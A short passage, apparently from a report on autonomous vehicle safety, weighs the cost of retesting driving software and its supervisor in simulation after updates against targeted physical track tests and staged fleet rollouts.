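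The two sides are partly discussing different things, because a manufacturer can retest a system without asking an authority to approve it again. Retesting in simulation takes fairly little computing time. Warner and colleagues needed 47 seconds per drive for their truck, and at that rate 100 machines would run 10,000 scenarios in about an hour and 20 minutes. Skipping this retest after a change to the agent or the supervisor is hard to justify, and the test should include both running together.

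Physical tests cost far more than simulation, so it makes sense to choose them based on what the update changes. New braking behaviour needs track tests of braking, while a retrained camera network needs tests with real images in different weather. Releasing the update to a few cars first, with monitoring, limits the harm from anything these tests miss. But a small group of cars may take weeks to meet a rare situation, so a staged release that lasts only a few days will mostly reveal common problems.
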